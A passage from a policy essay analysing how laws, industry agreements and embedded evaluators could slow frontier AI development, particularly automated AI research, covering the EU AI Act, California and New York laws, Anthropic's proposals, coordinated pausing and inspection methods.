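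A law can change the payoffs with a penalty. If B stops, A gains 10 by continuing, so the expected penalty has to be more than 10 to deter it. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to be above 20, and if it catches one in ten, above 100.

An agreement that nobody can check doesn't change the payoffs in the table, since each developer still gains 10 by quietly breaking it. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept". Inspection would make such an offer worth more, because a developer that catches its rival cheating can resume work. If the payoffs are monthly and the pause is meant to last a year, a developer that cheats gains 10 for every month it stays hidden and loses 40 for every month after that. It therefore gains overall only if it can hide the cheating for more than 9.6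 months.

That result suggests even slow inspections could sustain an agreement. But it assumes the payoffs stay the same from month to month, and with automated AI research they might not. A developer that spent six hidden months building much better AI researchers could be so far ahead that its rival's return would hardly matter. Inspectors therefore need to work faster at this threshold than at others.

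### What the law requires now

The main laws use computation and revenue to determine which developers they cover, then leave those developers to set their own capability thresholds. Transformer favoured roughly this approach, in which governments require companies to write commitments and keep them.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories divide each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that their models haven't reached. They may keep developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code therefore has the form of an if-then commitment, with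 each company defining its own tiers.

| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Developers that train with more than 10^26 FLOP; those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | Large developers, with limits close to California's |
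| Capability thresholds | Each developer defines its own tiers | Each developer describes its own | Each developer describes its own |
| AI research automation | The code lists it among the abilities to consider | Not named | Not named |
| Internal use | The code covers development and use, but the Act is aimed at models on the EU market | The framework must cover it, and the state receives regular risk summaries | Similar to California |
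| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei classes all three states' laws as transparency legislation, which makes developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and incidents.

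The most helpful part of California's law for anyone worried about automated AI research is its rule on internal use. A large developer must send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months. But the law defines a catastrophe by the deaths or damage from a single incident. A model that doubled the pace of AI research would cause no such incident, so a developer could probably leave the speed-up out of its summaries.

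The American fines are too small to change developers' incentives. A $1 million fine is about 18 hours of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and only minutes of revenue for the largest developers. The EU's maximum fine is about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size, which might be enough to change incentives, though a lead of several weeks over a rival could still be worth more.

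California also punishes a developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to publish a modest one. A legal duty to keep promises is useful only if the law also sets a minimum for what companies promise. Anthropic wrote its weaker "frontier compliance framework" to comply with SB 53. thezvi takes this as a sign that when it suits them, companies will write one report for the law and another that they mean.

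### What Anthropic wants the law to do

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported disclosure laws first. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so he feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. His reasoning is nearly the opposite of the argument for deciding how to respond before an ability appears. He now worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology, a result of waiting until the danger was obvious.

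He wants governments to treat frontier models more like aircraft, which have to pass technical tests, and to be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic (2026) gave details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published alongside the essay in June. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

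The limit on computation is a tenth of California's, but a developer must also meet one of the financial tests to be covered. A developer that earned $300 million and spent $800 million on research would be exempt, however capable its models were. Anthropic expects the computation needed for a dangerous model to fall and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. Until then, a government agency would review the limits at least once a year.

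Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development. Automated research counts only in fields where it could accelerate or amplify the other three risks. AI research ought to qualify, since better models increase all three, but a developer could argue that a particular speed-up does not qualify.

Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal models substantially riskier than its public ones. Anthropic says reports may need to be more frequent if progress accelerates. An independent evaluator would see the full text of each report and publish a review of it.

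Anthropic was less definite about how a government should stop a dangerous model, and offered several options. In one, an agency could act if reports were missing, or if the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough or had too little time or access. It could also act if a risk assessment found that the company's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards. This last trigger is a risk threshold with no numerical value. The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to deploy more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

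None of these remedies would let the agency stop a training run. Under Amodei's November principles, the authorities could block training and internal use as well as release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and again before using it internally. They would also accept embedded evaluators and observe the waiting period. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.

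Under the fifth principle, the authorities could also stop training or deployment if a model reached a certain level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. This is a capability-threshold commitment written into law, with a regulator making the decision. The regulator would face the same difficulties that companies have had with their own thresholds, including where to set them and how to tell when a model has reached one. But it would have less to lose than a company by declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

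The Greek business news outlet Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026) noted that the principles came out shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Some politicians think the principles are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

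### Who would gain from the rules?

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the rules would depend on outside bodies controlled by Anthropic, its investors or its founders' friends. The record doesn't support the claim of control. METR, the evaluator closest to Anthropic, has publicly disputed parts of two of the company's risk reports. But the field is small, and people in it know each other. Karnofsky, for example, worked with METR before he joined Anthropic.

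Anthropic's framework includes some sensible protections, such as paying evaluators from a common fund and making them wait before they take a job with a developer. The most useful may be to rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and assign the best ones to companies at random, because evaluators have less reason to be lenient if it can't win them more business.

A regulator can also be too close to the companies, or belong to a government that doesn't want the rules enforced. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. An agency that answered to him might have the power to stop a training run and never use it. Court review, which limits agencies that go too far, does little about inaction unless the law lets someone sue to make the agency act.

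Brivael Le Pogam, the AI entrepreneur who objected to the officials' power, also complains that rules made for companies with many lawyers let incumbents write them and keep others out. The revenue and spending tests partly address this complaint, because they would exempt small start-ups. The burden falls most heavily on companies just above the limit. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 4 percent of revenue from a company that earned $500 million, but only 0.04 percent from one that earned $50 billion. A law could phase in the duties. Exempting small developers completely would be risky if AI systems that do research eventually let a small team do the work of a large one.

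### Would China catch up?

The most serious objection is that China may not follow, and its strength depends on how much a rule slows American developers. In his November essay, Amodei says that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The table assumes a nine-month lead and that Chinese developers continue at the pace both countries had before the rule.

| Fall in American pace | Time until a nine-month lead is gone |
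|---|---|
| 7.5% (rough estimate for a 60-day waiting period) | 10 years |
| 20% | 3 years 9 months |
| 50% | 1 year 6 months |
| 100% (a halt) | 9 months |

Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long American halt but a weak one against a waiting period. The table probably overstates how fast the American lead would shrink, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. But the lead could still end suddenly if someone stole the model weights.

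InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to protect the American lead by blocking shipments to China of AI chips and the equipment to make them, and by cutting off remote access from China to data centres. He also wants stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. If these measures worked, American developers could slow down more without losing their lead. The measures might also make China less willing to discuss a joint limit.

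### A plan for pausing together

Companies could also agree among themselves to stop. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out in 2023 how this might happen:

1. Developers, or outside testers, test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, stops releasing them, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
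3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and builds safeguards, ideally while a third party oversees the investigation.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme removes the worst outcome in the payoff table, in which one developer stops while its rival continues. It also gives each company a reason to help the others with safety, because if one company fails a test, they all stop.

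A company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test, or arrange one, because the resulting pause would give it time to catch up. A leader might trigger a pause to hold back its rivals. Open test methods and protection for whistleblowers would make both kinds of manipulation harder. Developers might also keep improving their algorithms during the pause, then combine the improvements in one large jump when it ended.

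Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, or all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when it told them to. A law could also require them to pause. A company that signed a contract could still break it and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would help and what companies would accept, but they want the law to require pauses eventually.

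Competition law is a serious obstacle to agreements between rival developers. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement among the leading developers to stop making better products closely resembles what these laws were meant to prevent, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence.

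A shared auditor might avoid the problem with competition law. Each developer would make its own agreement with the auditor, which would tell the other developers about any failed test, so the companies would not discuss their plans with one another. Alaga and Schuett are not antitrust lawyers and recommend getting a legal opinion. Governments have exempted other industries from competition law for important public purposes, and an exemption for AI safety would be a more secure legal basis than separate agreements with an auditor.

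The scheme fits AI research automation less well than it fits bioweapons. If a model fails a test because it is too capable at AI research, almost every frontier model is "similar", so the pause would cover the whole field. Alaga and Schuett are also more certain that developers should stop publishing related research than that they should stop doing it. But when AI automates AI research, the research itself is the danger, and a company could obey a ban on publication while its AI systems kept doing research.

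### Promises made in 2026

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Reece (2026) quotes its view that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". The signatories spoke for themselves and could not commit their employers. An option to slow down is easier to support than a pause, but it requires preparation. To slow down together at short notice, the companies would need an agreed trigger, an exemption from competition law and inspectors already in place.

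On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would put the public at risk. Microsoft and Amazon, which had set thresholds for AI research, were not among the six.

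Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body. Alaga and Schuett suggested a similar role for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023, which could have required its members to promise to pause. A standards body could at least settle how to measure the pace of AI research, which the three companies now define very differently. It would do little to change the companies' incentives unless a company lost something by leaving it or breaking its rules.

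### What an inspector can check

A large training run is hard to hide. An inspector can check chip purchases and electricity records without ever seeing the company's code.

Automated AI research leaves far fewer traces. From outside, a model doing research looks like a model answering customers, because it uses the same chips and the same power. A company with 200,000 chips could give 10,000 of them, or 5 percent, to research agents. An inspector who could estimate the customers' share of the work only to within 5 percent of the total would not be able to detect the agents. The company could also spread the agents across several sites.

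In its own slowdown, Anthropic postponed a large pretraining run but continued small-scale internal research, Mynavi News reports. It has also put off the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times. An outsider with electricity records might confirm that no large run was under way, but couldn't tell from them what the smaller projects were doing or whether staff were using the postponed model. According to Tech Trenches, no outsider saw the original schedule, so outsiders must also take Anthropic's word for the length of the delay.

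Technical checks can help with part of this. An auditor can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's weights, and later confirm that the company is running the same model. Alaga and Schuett recommend a similar check because the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested was not the version OpenAI released. But a hash doesn't show what anyone asked the model to do, so someone also has to read the company's records.

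The best argument for embedded evaluators is that without them, an AI company chooses what to disclose about its models. Anthropic had already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October, six METR employees received company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can remove certain narrow kinds of information, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal.

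Evaluators with this access could question staff and see when a model finished training, who used it and for which projects. But Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and its models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks, because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details if the stakes justify it. Without those details, an evaluator might see that a model had improved sharply but be unable to tell whether an AI system had found a better design.

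Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right if they have to read everything. They can check a narrow rule with a random sample. If a fraction *q* of the company's research jobs break the rule and the evaluators examine *n* of them, then:

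chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1 percent of jobs break the rule, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including a violation. At an hour per job, six people could check the sample in under two weeks. If only one job in 1,000 breaks the rule, they need about 3,000 jobs for the same chance, which would take 12 or 13 weeks. So six people could catch a company that ignored a waiting period, but they might miss one important experiment.

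A sample of jobs from the log is useful only if the log is complete. A company that meant to cheat would leave out the forbidden jobs, so the evaluators should also compare the chip time in the log with the time the chips were running. The evaluators would also have to recognise a violation, which could be difficult since a job that improves a training method may look like routine maintenance.

How embedded evaluators' findings are used matters as much as what the evaluators can see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. It proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly whether those claims are true. That would suit an agreement between rivals, since Google would need to know only whether Anthropic used a new model for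 AI research during the waiting period, not how Anthropic trains its models. An auditor who worked at both companies could answer yes or no without revealing either company's methods.

For this to work, the companies would have to trust the same auditor. Each company now chooses its own evaluators, and according to the Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's arrangement with METR offers a useful precedent, because METR's other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects, can't see the embedded team's work. A shared auditor would need the same separation between its teams at rival companies, with only the answers passing between them.

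An agreement with China could not use this method soon, because neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its developers' research logs. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't let either side check what the other is building. A first agreement on limits would probably have to cover large training runs, which can be detected from chips and electricity use, and leave each country to inspect its own developers' use of AI in research.
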